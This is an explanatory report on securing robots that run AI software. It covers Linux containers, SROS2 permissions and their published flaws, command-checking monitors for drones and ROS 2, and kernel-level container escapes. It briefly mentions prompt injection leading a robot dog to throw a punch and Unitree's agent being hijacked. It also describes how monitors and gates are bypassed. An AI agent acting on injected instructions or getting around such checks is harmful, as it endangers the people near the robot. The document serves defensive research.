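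Both neural networks were tiny by current standards. The pendulum's network had 769 parameters, and the rover's had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They ran on ordinary processor cores, whereas vision-language-action models can have billions of parameters and normally need a graphics processor or another accelerator. The researchers did not study accelerators or fully analyze the delays that larger models would cause, leaving both to future work.

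## The case for containers and permissions within Linux

The rover's builders kept Linux on its safe side to use existing drivers for the lidar and motors. Most robot developers depend on Linux in the same way. Surve and colleagues describe humanoids as reliant on Linux, ROS middleware and over-the-air updates. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), who helped to start ROS 2 and so is not a neutral judge, writes in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* that most robotics engineers use ROS. According to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*, package downloads probably exceed a billion a year and are now overwhelmingly for ROS 2. Downloads don't measure the number of robots, since one build system may download the same package many times.

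A company with robots already in the field would need months or years to move them to a hypervisor or microkernel, because it would have to find or write drivers, port its AI software and test the whole machine again. But it can tighten the permissions on its existing Linux services in an ordinary software update. The practical case for containers and permissions is that many developers can add them today, so they will prevent more harm than stronger designs that few will adopt.

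Using containers means accepting the weakness of a shared kernel, but by the researchers' accounts, none of the published attacks on Unitree robots needed a kernel flaw. The attackers relied on excessive permissions, which Linux has had ways to restrict for years.

### What each Linux mechanism restricts

A program on Linux must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or send a packet. The kernel can deny the request. Linux has five main mechanisms for limiting a program, and a container usually combines several of them.

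Namespaces limit what a program can see. A chatbot in its own mount namespace sees only the folders that the developer has placed there, so it cannot open or change the walking program's files. In its own process namespace, it cannot see or stop other programs. A network namespace has its own network connections and firewall rules, and a chatbot in one with no outside connection cannot reach the internet. A user namespace can make a program appear to be root inside the container while the rest of the machine treats it as an ordinary account. Docker, the most common container tool, leaves user namespaces off by default.

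Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and other resources a program can use. A developer might allow the chatbot 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, on one named core, and 500 megabytes of memory. If the chatbot uses up its processor time, the kernel pauses it until the next 100-millisecond period. If it needs more memory than its limit and the kernel cannot free any, the kernel kills it. Control groups can also cap the number of processes, which stops a program from paralysing the machine by endlessly copying itself.

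System-call filters (seccomp in Linux) limit the kinds of request a program can make to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and an image decoder needs only a small fraction of them. A filter can block the rest, including the calls that start programs or load code into the kernel. This also prevents an attacker from exploiting flaws in the blocked calls. The filter can check only the type of call and some simple arguments, so it can stop a program from opening any files but cannot distinguish one file name from another.

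Linux capabilities, which are unrelated to seL4's capabilities, divide the powers of root into about 40 pieces. One lets a program change network settings, another lets it change the clock, and another lets it load kernel modules. If the Wi-Fi set-up service on the Unitree robots had run under an ordinary account with only the network-settings capability, an attacker could still have run a command by entering it as a Wi-Fi password, but that command could not have replaced the walking software.

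Mandatory access control enforces rules that a program cannot change, even if it runs as root. AppArmor, the version that comes with Ubuntu, uses a profile for each program. A profile might let the chatbot read its language files, write to one folder and use the network, while the kernel blocks everything else. AppArmor also has a learning mode that records violations without blocking them, which helps developers write a profile for a program they don't fully understand.

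Developers can apply these limits without a container. On most Linux systems, the program systemd starts background services, and a few lines in a service's settings file can give that service its own view of the file system, a processor quota, a system-call filter, a short list of capabilities and an AppArmor profile.

Some common settings can also remove much of a container's protection. DDS programs normally find each other by broadcasting on the local network, which often fails across Docker's virtual networks. Many ROS developers therefore let the container share the robot's network, which removes the network isolation. Others start containers in "privileged" mode so that cameras and motor interfaces work without further configuration. This mode gives the container every Linux capability and access to every device, and turns off Docker's default system-call filter and AppArmor profile.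 An intruder with root access inside such a container can do almost as much as one with root access outside it.

### How SROS2 controls access to topics

The Linux kernel does not control access by ROS topic. A program can send camera images and motor commands through the same network connection, and a firewall that allows one will usually allow the other. Robot developers therefore need a second set of permissions inside ROS.

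The first version of ROS had no such permissions, so any node could publish on any topic or shut down another node. *SROS* (2016) proposed placing a list of permissions in each node's digital certificate and compared these lists to AppArmor profiles. Its successor for ROS 2, SROS2, uses the security features of DDS. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) describe the tools, which they helped write, in *SROS2*.

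The robot's owner first creates two certificate authorities, which are pairs of cryptographic keys that the owner uses to sign documents. The identity authority signs certificates that state who a program is, and the permissions authority signs files that state what it may do. The owner then divides the robot's programs into enclaves. An enclave is a process, or a group of processes, with one identity and one set of permissions. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, lists the six files that each enclave needs:

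- its own private key
- its certificate, signed by the identity authority
- the certificates of the two authorities, which take up two files
- a signed governance file, with rules for the whole network, such as whether to encrypt traffic
- a signed permissions file, with the topics this enclave may publish or subscribe to

When two programs connect over the network, each sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. They agree on a shared secret, which they use to encrypt their messages. Each also checks the other's permissions file. If a hijacked chatbot publishes a motor command, the motor controller ignores it because the chatbot's signed file doesn't list the topic for motor commands. The chatbot cannot add the topic to its file without invalidating the signature.

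Writing the permissions by hand would take a long time on a robot with dozens of nodes, so SROS2 can generate a draft from a running robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, with standard navigation software. The tool records which topics are in use at one instant and can miss brief exchanges, such as a single request from one node to another. Developers then have to run the robot with the permissions enforced, check the logs for refused messages, add the missing permissions and try again. The draft also permits everything the robot was doing when it was recorded, including things it did not need to do, so someone should read it before signing.

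### A policy for three components

A made-up robot can illustrate how the Linux and ROS permissions work together. It has an inference module, a data processor for uploaded documents, and a network service that connects to the maker's cloud. A small fourth program, the motion gate, is the only one that may publish on the motor topic. It receives proposed motions from the inference module and movement requests from the network service, and determines what to pass on.

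| Component | What it may do | What the policy stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference module | Read camera topics and model files; publish proposed motions | Sending video to the internet; replacing the model; commanding the motors directly | A dangerous proposed motion |
| Data processor | Read and write one upload folder; publish the text it extracts | Starting another program; writing elsewhere; opening an internet connection | False or hostile text |
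| Network service | Connect to named hosts; publish movement requests; read status reports | Contacting other servers; commanding the motors directly; reading camera topics | A harmful request from a permitted host or a stolen account |

The inference module still needs a network, because DDS uses one to deliver the camera images. The developer can attach the module's container to a virtual network that links the robot's own programs and has no route outside. The model files sit in a read-only folder, so an intruder cannot swap in a different model, and the SROS2 permissions file lets the module read the camera topics and write only to the proposed-motion topic. If an attacker takes over the module with a malformed image, they cannot download more tools or control the motors directly. But the policy would not have stopped VicOne's robot dog from throwing a punch in response to a flyer, because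 the module would have sent the punch as a proposed motion.

The module also needs the graphics processor, which it reaches through a large driver in the kernel. A system-call filter cannot block access to that driver without disabling the AI, so the driver remains a possible way out of the container.

An AppArmor profile that gives the data processor no permission to execute files prevents it from starting a shell or any other program. An attacker who exploits a memory error can still run instructions inside the data processor, but only with its permissions. The profile also keeps uploads in their folder. On the G1, banning only the chatbot from executing files would not have stopped the attack, because a different service ran the uploaded file. The service that runs scripts needs its own profile, with no access to uploads. Marking the upload folder as non-executable is not enough either,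 because an interpreter stored elsewhere can still read a script from the folder and run it.

The rule about named hosts is hard to enforce with a Linux firewall alone, because the firewall checks numerical addresses and cloud services change theirs often. Developers usually send the traffic through a small relay program that checks the host's name. Even perfect enforcement would not block an attack that goes through a permitted host. On the G1, the permitted hosts would have included Unitree's own cloud service, which one of the 2026 attacks relied on.

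Components can also leak data together while each obeys its own policy. Suppose the developer later lets the inference module add a small picture of each person it detects to the status reports. The network service is allowed to read those reports and contact the cloud, so it can now send the pictures out. Pandya, Kumar and colleagues identify this as a weakness of ROS 2, which does not control what a component does with data it is allowed to read. Their system, Picaros, adds information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

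These protections depend on the components running as separate processes. Developers often combine several ROS 2 nodes in one process to avoid passing large images between programs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that such nodes share one enclave, so if the inference module and the motion gate ran in the same process, both would have permission to command the motors. An intruder in either one could also read and change the memory of both.

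An AI agent needs finer divisions than an ordinary inference module, because it can choose and run tools as well as produce motions. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey ways of separating the language model from the tools that carry out its decisions. They argue that structural limits work better than instructions in the model's prompt, and that a robot should be able to check, delay or block a decision before it becomes an action. The robot research they cite is mostly about attacks and benchmarks, and the containment methods they list are for agents in general. On the made-up robot, a developer could apply the idea by running each tool as a separate process with its own policy. The prompt injection against Unitree's built-in agent would then have given the attackers only the permissions of the tool they tricked the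 agent into using.

### Flaws in SROS2's access control

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues reported four flaws that affected the three most widely used versions of ROS 2 at the time (*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*). ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they built a formal model of only the functions that carry messages between nodes. They then used a model checker, which explores the states a model can reach, to search for violations of six security requirements. This method finds real flaws but cannot rule out others.

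Their attacker has full control of one robot in a group and holds a valid certificate for it. The flaws were:

- Old permissions files still worked. When the owner replaced a file with a stricter one, the attacker could keep the old copy and load it again, since its signature remained valid.
- SROS2 read the permissions only when a node started. An attacker could keep the old permissions by refusing to restart.
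- By default, SROS2 signed some of the information that surrounds each message without encrypting it, which revealed which nodes used which topics.
- Permissions files were readable text, and many in the official examples also listed the permissions of other nodes.

The researchers first attacked robots in simulation. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot received access to the automatic doors in whichever zone it was cleaning. It saved each old permissions file until it had access to all the doors and could close them in front of other robots. The researchers then tried the attacks on three real TurtleBot3 robots running warehouse software. The attacking robot sent false positions on another robot's topic, and the central planner used them to calculate the victim's route. The victim drove into walls and other robots, but stopped instead when the researchers switched on its obstacle avoidance.

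The two flaws that let an attacker keep old permissions matter most in fleets whose permissions change from task to task. A single robot whose permissions never change has no older, broader permissions file for an attacker to reuse. On a single robot running Linux, a supervising program outside the container can also kill a node and restart it with new permissions. The owner in the researchers' scenario could not do this because the attacker controlled the whole machine.

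Open Robotics, which maintained ROS 2, acknowledged the flaws and updated the development version with instructions for revoking certificates manually. Deng and colleagues noted that a complete, automatic fix did not yet exist. They published their own encryption scheme as an add-on, and it kept the attacking robot from using topics without permission.

The next stable release, Humble, let an enclave include a certificate revocation list, which identifies certificates that other programs should no longer trust, according to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*. The owner still has to write the list and deliver it to every robot. Fazzari's description ties a permissions file to a program's name, so the old file may remain usable if an owner revokes a certificate and issues a new one under the same name. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*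 (2026), a survey, still lists poor revocation among SROS2's design weaknesses.

A more serious flaw lay in the DDS software beneath SROS2. Some versions checked permissions files incorrectly, so an attacker with any valid certificate could forge permissions and take full control of the network, according to NIST's *CVE-2023-24010 Detail* (2025). The remedy in Alias Robotics' *RVD#3347* (2023) shows that the software accepted a signature from anyone whose certificate led back to the permissions authority, when it should have accepted only the authority's own signature. SROS2 allows the same authority to issue identity certificates and sign permissions, and in that case every node already holds a certificate that the faulty check would accept.

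A group that included several of SROS2's authors found this flaw in December 2022. The record by Alias Robotics covers OpenDDS, and CVELogic's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) lists the same fault in Cyclone DDS, which ROS 2 can also use. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10. Alias Robotics describes how to correct the check but gives no date for a fix in OpenDDS, so owners need to find out whether their version has one.

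Even a flawless SROS2 would protect a message only after a node hands it over. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, showed that malicious code running alongside a node can change its messages before SROS2 signs and encrypts them. The code needs no root access, stolen keys or kernel flaw. The researchers ran a pick-and-place task on a Franka robot arm 100 times with SROS2 and 100 times without it. In every run, they made the arm do something else while false readings made the operator's screen show the normal task. SROS2 delivered those readings as genuine because they came from a node with a valid certificate.

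In their scenario, the malicious code arrives inside a container or package that a developer has downloaded. Shen and colleagues counted 4,429 ROS-related images, the files from which Docker creates containers. The main verified publishers accounted for 89.8 per cent of 74.7 million downloads, but about 4,400 images from other publishers together had 7.6 million. The researchers do not suggest that these images are malicious. If an image is compromised, its container protects the rest of the robot, but the node inside runs alongside the attacker's code.

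Separate containers would have made this attack harder. A downloaded visualisation tool in its own container cannot alter the messages of an arm controller in another. The attack also sent the arm's data to an outside computer, which simulated the normal task and returned the false readings. Blocking internet access would have cut that link, although an attacker could instead replay a recording stored on the robot. Shen and colleagues recommend that trusted hardware at the sensor sign each reading, so that software that handles it later cannot change it unnoticed. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the findings and discussed them at a project management meeting. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, also found ways around ROS 2's isolation when software from several parties shares a robot.

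### How often developers turn SROS2 on

ROS 2 leaves all of these protections off by default. To enable them, a developer must set one variable to exactly "true". Any other value, including "True", leaves security off. Even then, ROS 2 starts in a permissive mode in which, as Fazzari explains, a program whose security files are missing still runs, but without protection. Programs with security enabled won't communicate with it, so the developer may notice only that some messages have stopped arriving. The developer has to separately select a strict mode, which prevents such a program from starting.

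There is little evidence on actual use. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73 per cent of participants thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26 per cent said their organisations had invested. That survey predates 2023 and did not measure the use of SROS2. The 2026 survey of four-legged robots reports that many ROS 2 systems have security only partly configured, even though their developers believe they are using it. An investor's column in RoboticsTomorrow, *The Missing Layers in the Robotics Security Stack*, also asserts that many robots run with security off or misconfigured, but gives no figures. The unencrypted DDS traffic inside the G1 is a confirmed case on a commercial robot, but one model is not enough to estimate a rate.

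More work on the defaults and tools may be coming. In the Open Robotics forum thread *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*, RoboticsTehnologis asked whether operators did anything about security after setting up a robot. The only person who replied could not answer, but said that the Open Source Robotics Alliance, which oversees ROS, was about to begin work on improving ROS security.

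## The case for monitoring behaviour and checking commands

Some channels have to stay open even when SROS2 is switched on and every program has a strict AppArmor profile. A planner must be able to request movement, so a hijacked or mistaken planner can use the same channel to request a harmful movement. A permissions file cannot separate harmful requests from good ones, because both come from an authorised program on an authorised topic.

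People who favour monitoring want the robot to check what its components do with their permissions. Surve and colleagues recommend using every interface between components to enforce who may communicate and what they may send, check that what they send is within safe bounds, and keep a record for auditors. SROS2 enforces who may write to a topic, but judging whether a command is safe takes information that a permissions file doesn't hold, such as the robot's speed or the commands it has already accepted.

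### Written rules and learned models

An anomaly monitor needs a definition of normal behaviour. Engineers can write one as rules, for example that only the camera node may publish on the camera's topic, or that the arm must stay folded while the robot drives. Rules are predictable and easy to read, but they cover only the problems that someone foresaw. Alternatively, a program can learn a model of normal behaviour from recordings of the robot at work and raise an alarm when later behaviour doesn't fit. A learned monitor may notice an attack that nobody has described, but it may also raise an alarm the first time the robot carries an unusually heavy box, and engineers may struggle to find out why.

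*Towards a Robotic Intrusion Prevention System* (Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intrusion detection systems, which only report problems, from intrusion prevention systems, which intervene. A false alarm from a detection system wastes some of an operator's time, but one from a prevention system can halt a delivery or make a drone ignore its pilot. This is a reason to let well-tested rules block commands and to use learned models mainly for alerts, though not every design does so. *ROS-Defender*, by Rivera, Lagraa and colleagues, combined anomaly detection with automatic blocking in the network for the first version of ROS. Martín and colleagues note that Rivera and colleagues later criticised its performance.

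A monitor that blocks commands usually works as a gate between the sender and the receiver. It can stop a command before it arrives, but every command has to wait for the check, and if the gate crashes, no commands get through. A monitor that only observes receives its own copy of each message. It doesn't delay the original, so the robot may start to carry out a harmful command before the monitor reacts.

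### Keeping the monitor out of an intruder's reach

A check that runs inside the component it monitors offers little protection against a break-in, because an intruder who can change the component's memory can also change the check. A separate program on the same Linux system is safer, but an intruder with root access can stop it or send messages around it. The monitor therefore needs its own sandbox, and commands must be able to reach the motors only through the monitor.

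The monitor also needs readings that the intruder can't alter. SROS2 doesn't guarantee this, as Shen and colleagues showed with their robot arm. If a monitor gets the robot's height from a hijacked component, the intruder can supply any number. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem on their pendulum by connecting the sensors to the same partition as the monitor.

### A parachute command during a climb

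Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, show with a drone why isolation and checking need each other. Many drones receive orders from a ground control station through MAVLink, a protocol with more than 300 commands. The flight controller, the software that keeps the drone in the air, carries them out. One command opens the drone's parachute. The documentation for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight controller, lists four conditions for using it:

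- The motors are armed.
- The drone is not in either of two acrobatic flight modes.
- The barometer shows that the drone is not gaining height.
- The drone is above a minimum height set by the operator.

In earlier tests that Amorim and colleagues cite, ArduPilot did not enforce these conditions, and an attacker could open the parachute while the drone was climbing. They call this a stealthy attack, meaning one that does harm with commands the protocol allows.

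Suppose a disgruntled employee controls the ground station and has also found a flaw in the drone's Wi-Fi driver. One defence is to put the networking stack in its own seL4 partition, as the HACMS engineers did with the helicopter's untrusted software. The employee then cannot use the Wi-Fi flaw to reach the flight controller's memory. However, the networking stack must still deliver commands from the ground station, so it delivers the employee's parachute command, and the flight controller executes it.

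Another defence is DATUM, a monitor that Amorim and several of the same colleagues had built earlier. DATUM checks each command against written rules before the flight controller receives it, so it would reject a parachute command during a climb. But if DATUM shares a Linux system with the Wi-Fi driver, the employee can exploit the driver, gain root access and redirect incoming packets to the flight controller so that they bypass DATUM and the parachute opens.

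Amorim and colleagues combined the two defences by running two copies of Linux on seL4, with the networking stack in one and the flight controller and DATUM in the other. The networking stack decodes each MAVLink message and writes it to a block of shared memory. A small program on the other side reads the message, and DATUM checks it before the flight controller can act on it. The networking stack cannot send packets directly to the flight controller, so an intruder there cannot bypass the check. The intruder can still invent commands or hold back real ones, but an invented parachute command has to pass the same test as one from the ground station.

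### Limits that depend on other settings

Checking that a number falls within a fixed range is not always enough. PX4, another open-source flight controller, has 200 settings that the ground station can change. One limits how fast the drone may pitch, or tilt forwards and backwards. Its default is 220 degrees per second, and PX4 accepts anything up to 1,800. In earlier tests, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second crashed the drone when two related settings were high, even though every setting was within its permitted range.

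DATUM can compare a new setting with the current values of the others, but someone has to find the right rule. The paper's example formula multiplies three related settings, each with an adjustable weight, to get the highest pitch rate allowed. One of those settings is zero by default, so the limit would be zero on a drone with standard settings. With positive weights, the formula would also allow a higher pitch rate as the settings rise, although the crash happened when two of them were high. Amorim and colleagues suggest finding the weights by fuzzing (automatically testing large numbers of values), which might produce a good limit, but probably not with this formula.

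### What the drone tests measured

The researchers tested the design in simulation with both flight controllers on a route of 25 waypoints. They measured how long messages took and how much memory the system used:

| Set-up | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| Networking isolated with seL4 | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
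| Isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

DATUM added about a quarter of a millisecond and 14 megabytes in both cases. On ArduPilot, the added delay was within the margin of error. Most of the extra delay on PX4 came from isolation, which made messages take more than six times as long. Amorim and colleagues attribute this mainly to their simple way of sharing memory, in which a program constantly checks for new messages instead of sleeping until one arrives. They report that the ground station could still control the drone reliably.

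To test detection, the researchers sent DATUM the messages for three known attacks, and it identified all three. This is limited evidence because they had written rules for those attacks in advance. They did not report trying to break out of the networking partition and have not flown the system on a real drone. They expect similar results in real flight because the simulated and physical drones share much of their code.

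A rule can also block a command that would have helped. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute when the rules forbid it, to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. They accept this risk because unskilled pilots make mistakes too, and they let engineers adjust the rules to suit their pilots.

### Rules about the order of messages

Messages that look harmless individually can form a harmful sequence. To upload a mission, the ground station first announces how many waypoints it will send. The drone then requests them in order and should confirm success only after receiving them all. In one reported incident, a failed upload stayed in a drone's memory, and during a later mission the drone began to follow the old waypoints. A monitor that checked the drone's motion against the laws of physics would have found nothing wrong, because the drone was flying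 normally toward those waypoints.

DATUM can prevent this by keeping track of the exchange. If the ground station announces ten waypoints, DATUM checks that exactly ten follow, without repeats. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025), the original paper on DATUM, recommends it as a way to stop attacks on unpatched bugs. Operators may need such a tool for a long time because the maintainers of flight controllers regard few of these flaws as problems and fix even fewer, according to Amorim and colleagues.

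DATUM was hard to use, however, because engineers had to mix their rules with pieces of mathematical proof. Its monitor also relied on a programming language whose automatic memory management takes up space and can cause unpredictable pauses. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement called Platum. For each message, an engineer states only the sender, the receiver, the message's name and contents, and any condition it must meet. Platum checks the rules for faults, such as a point from which the exchange cannot continue, and turns them into a small C program. In simulation, the monitor's total delay was a quarter of DATUM's. Platum runs as a gate on the link between the ground station and the drone, so it still needs isolation to stop an intruder on the drone from sending commands that bypass it.

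### Rules and responses for ROS 2

MAVLink monitors check one link, but a ROS 2 robot may have hundreds of topics. Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024), in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*, built a monitor that can watch many of them. RIPS joins the robot's network as an ordinary node and uses three kinds of evidence: the list of nodes and topics, the messages themselves, and alerts from outside programs such as Snort, a conventional network monitor. Each rule consists of a condition, a question mark and a list of actions. A simplified rule to protect a camera might look like this:

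```
!topicsubscribercount("/front_camera", 0, 4) ?
    alert("unexpected camera subscriber"),
    trigger(COMPROMISED);
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies when the number of programs receiving the camera's images is outside the range from 0 to 4. RIPS then sends an alert and raises the robot's alert level to "compromised". Other rules can search messages for the byte patterns of known attack code, or pass a message to a small plug-in for closer inspection.

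The robot's engineers decide in advance how it should behave at each alert level. One level might switch off the camera, another might close part of a building to the robot, and the highest might halt the robot. By default, only a person can lower the level, but engineers can mark a level as "soft", which lets a rule lower it by one step.

The researchers tried RIPS on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, while it worked as a receptionist at a mock party. The application had more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. In the first test, an unauthorised program subscribed to the front camera. When RIPS checked the list of subscribers every half-second, the program received about 24 frames on average, or 0.8 seconds of video, before the robot switched the camera off. Checking every tenth of a second cut this to about 6 frames.

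In another test, a hijacked video recorder sent the robot a command to drive into a forbidden area. RIPS reacted after 0.83 seconds on average, enough time for the robot to travel 1.25 metres at top speed. The robot did not reach the area. RIPS monitors commands without intercepting them, so the navigation software had already received the order when RIPS responded.

The third test used a message containing known attack code. RIPS triggered a halt after 0.15 seconds on average when it watched only the topic that carried the message and checked for changes ten times a second. When it watched almost every topic, the median rose to 1.1 seconds and the average to 3.8. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues say the robot would travel less than 3 metres before halting in the worst case, but at top speed the robot would cover 5.7 metres in 3.8 seconds. They also report a standard deviation of 23 seconds,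 which is impossible for ten runs with that average, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint.

RIPS also slowed the whole application when it subscribed to one topic, a stream of three-dimensional points from the depth camera. The researchers excluded that topic and let engineers choose which others to monitor. They ran RIPS on a separate laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory, more than many robots could spare for a monitor.

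RIPS needs SROS2 to be on in strict mode, because its rules identify nodes by name and an impostor could otherwise use a trusted name. It also needs the network to deliver each message to all subscribers at once, so that a hijacked node cannot send a command to the motors without also sending it to RIPS. The researchers also assume that nobody has compromised RIPS itself. Well-written SROS2 permissions should have blocked the camera and navigation attacks without RIPS, so in those tests RIPS was a second defence in case the permissions were wrong.

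### Stopping long-running actions

The robot in the navigation test received its order through a ROS 2 action, the mechanism for tasks that take time, such as driving to a room. A program sends a goal to an action server, which accepts or rejects it. If the server accepts, it carries out the task and reports its progress and the result. Each action uses three request-and-reply services, including one for sending the goal, and two topics, including one for progress reports. RIPS does not monitor services, so it detected the attack indirectly, when the recorder subscribed to the navigation progress reports. An intruder who wrote their own software might be able to send the goal without subscribing.

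*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, November 2026) describes a more direct method. It extends ROSMonitoring, an existing tool that routes ROS messages through a gate. The gate sends each message to a separate program that checks it against the rules, then waits for the verdict. The extension uses each goal's identification number to connect all the messages about that goal.

Dropping a forbidden message may not stop an action. If ROSMonitoring drops a request to start driving, it also sends back a rejection, because the program that sent the request would otherwise keep waiting for an answer. If the robot is already driving, dropping a progress report only hides the problem, so ROSMonitoring has to send the action server a cancellation request with the goal's ID.

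Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Separate software packages controlled driving and arm movement, and neither had a complete picture of the other's work. The researchers added three rules:

- The robot may start driving only with its arm in one of two safe positions.
- It may not start a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not open its gripper while driving.

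In one scenario, the robot carried a box towards a destination five metres away and, after two metres, received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box when running without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and kept driving. In the other scenario, the monitor rejected an arm movement in the same way. Nobody had to modify the driving or arm software. The tests did not include a request to drive with the arm in an unsafe position.

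The researchers measured the delay with 7,600 workload combinations, using very short actions that calculated lists of numbers. Monitoring made a typical run 6.5 times as long. It typically added about 5 milliseconds per action for the shortest lists and 17 milliseconds for the longest, with no real rules for the monitor to evaluate. That delay would matter little on a one-minute drive, but a long drive can also produce many progress reports, each of which has to wait for the monitor's verdict. The tests ran one goal at a time, so they did not measure the delay when several actions compete for the monitor.

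Paltrinieri and Ferrando were mainly concerned with conflicting software, not intruders. The gate works because the robot's launch files redirect selected messages through it. A hijacked node might ignore the redirection and contact the action server directly, unless SROS2 permissions allow only the gate to do so.

### Checking an AI agent's commands

A gate can also give an AI agent a chance to correct itself. *ROSClaw* (2026) describes software that lets an AI agent control ROS 2 robots by calling tools. Before each call runs, a checker compares it with a list of permitted topics, services and actions, and with speed limits for direct movement commands. If the checker blocks a call, it returns the reason in a form the agent can use to make a new plan. An optional check blocks forward movement when the lidar detects an obstacle within 35 centimetres.

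The software logs blocked attempts as well as completed actions, so an engineer can see how often an agent tried to do something forbidden. A separate emergency stop works regardless of what the agent does. These checks would slow down a confused or manipulated agent that drives too fast, but they would not catch a permitted movement made for a bad reason.

### What commercial products offer

Companies sell monitoring for robots too, but public evidence of how well it works is scarce. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, makes the Robot Immune System, a program that runs on the robot. INCIBE's *The great robotic crusade* lists an adaptive firewall, data encryption, intrusion prevention and data loss prevention among the program's functions. The list describes what the product is meant to do and gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

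Alias Robotics had argued for this kind of monitoring in *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018), a guide to assessing robots' security. The guide tells assessors to check whether anyone monitors a robot's internal network as well as its outside connections, and whether alerts lead to action. It also acknowledges that limited hardware can make this difficult.

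In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020), researchers attacked industrial robots, some of which ran a security product called the Robot Immune System. The product protected those robots from direct attacks, but the researchers still hijacked two robots through the control stations that commanded them. A monitor on a robot is unlikely to flag a normal command from the usual control station unless the monitor also has rules about when that command is safe.

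### The EU's rule on software evidence

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will soon require manufacturers to build in some record-keeping. It replaces an older directive and, as Murphy (2026) explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, applies directly in member states. According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, new machines must identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. A robot would therefore have to record its maker's updates as well as an intruder's changes.

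This duty is narrower than monitoring behaviour. A log of software changes might satisfy it without raising an alarm, and a harmful command that leaves the software unchanged might not appear in the log. An intruder with root access might also erase the evidence unless the robot stores it where the intruder cannot reach it.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides give 14 January, the date in the original text, but a table from IBF Solutions shows that the EU later corrected it. In CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked in January 2026 to delay the requirements on protection against corruption, and some of those on control systems, until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. According to IBF Solutions, a technical standard that manufacturers need for the requirements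 on protection against corruption was running late.

The request appears to have failed. RISE's *Webinar*, an autumn 2026 notice from a Swedish research institute, still lists cybersecurity among the requirements that apply from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before that date can remain on sale.

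## Whether the boundaries hold in practice

DATUM and RIPS work only while an intruder stays inside the compromised component. Advocates of containers and advocates of partitions disagree about how likely that is, and since 2025 researchers have found ways to escape both.

### A shared kernel is a shared point of failure

Two containers on a robot can have separate folders, processes and networks, but the kernel records these divisions only as entries in its memory. When a program in a container opens a file, the kernel looks up which folders the container may see, then fetches the file with its own unlimited rights. An attacker who can change those entries, or make the kernel run their instructions, can reach any folder on the machine. The kernel also enforces the control groups, system-call filters and AppArmor profiles, so a single kernel flaw can defeat all of them.

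A system-call filter has to leave open the parts of the kernel that ordinary programs need. In September 2026 the security company DepthFirst published an attack that exploits a flaw in one of those parts, the code for local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Docker's default filter allows these sockets. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), code in a container could use the flaw to become root on the whole machine, despite the container's namespaces, control groups and filter. Kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu still had no fix on 23 September, after DepthFirst had released its attack code. Nobody had confirmed a real attack using the flaw.

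Many robots probably did not have this flaw because their software was old. The faulty code entered Linux in version 6.10, and developers also copied it into versions 6.1 and 6.6. JetPack, NVIDIA's software for its Jetson robot computers, used Linux 5.15 in JetPack 6 and 6.8 in the first releases of JetPack 7. However, another flaw, disclosed in July 2026, also let an ordinary account become root. It was 15 years old, so most robots that run Linux probably had it.

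DepthFirst used an AI model to find the socket flaw and argues that AI has made container escapes so much easier that nobody should treat a container as a security boundary. The company develops AI for finding vulnerabilities, so it stands to gain from this conclusion. But a researcher at OpenAI independently reported the same flaw, which suggests that attackers could find such flaws too.

A container's settings still affect whether a program inside it can exploit a kernel flaw. The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) covers four flaws with public attack code, three of which can be exploited only if ordinary programs may create user namespaces. A user namespace can protect the host, but creating one also gives a program access to kernel code that it could not otherwise use. Docker's default filter stops a program in a container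 from creating user namespaces, but privileged mode removes that filter.

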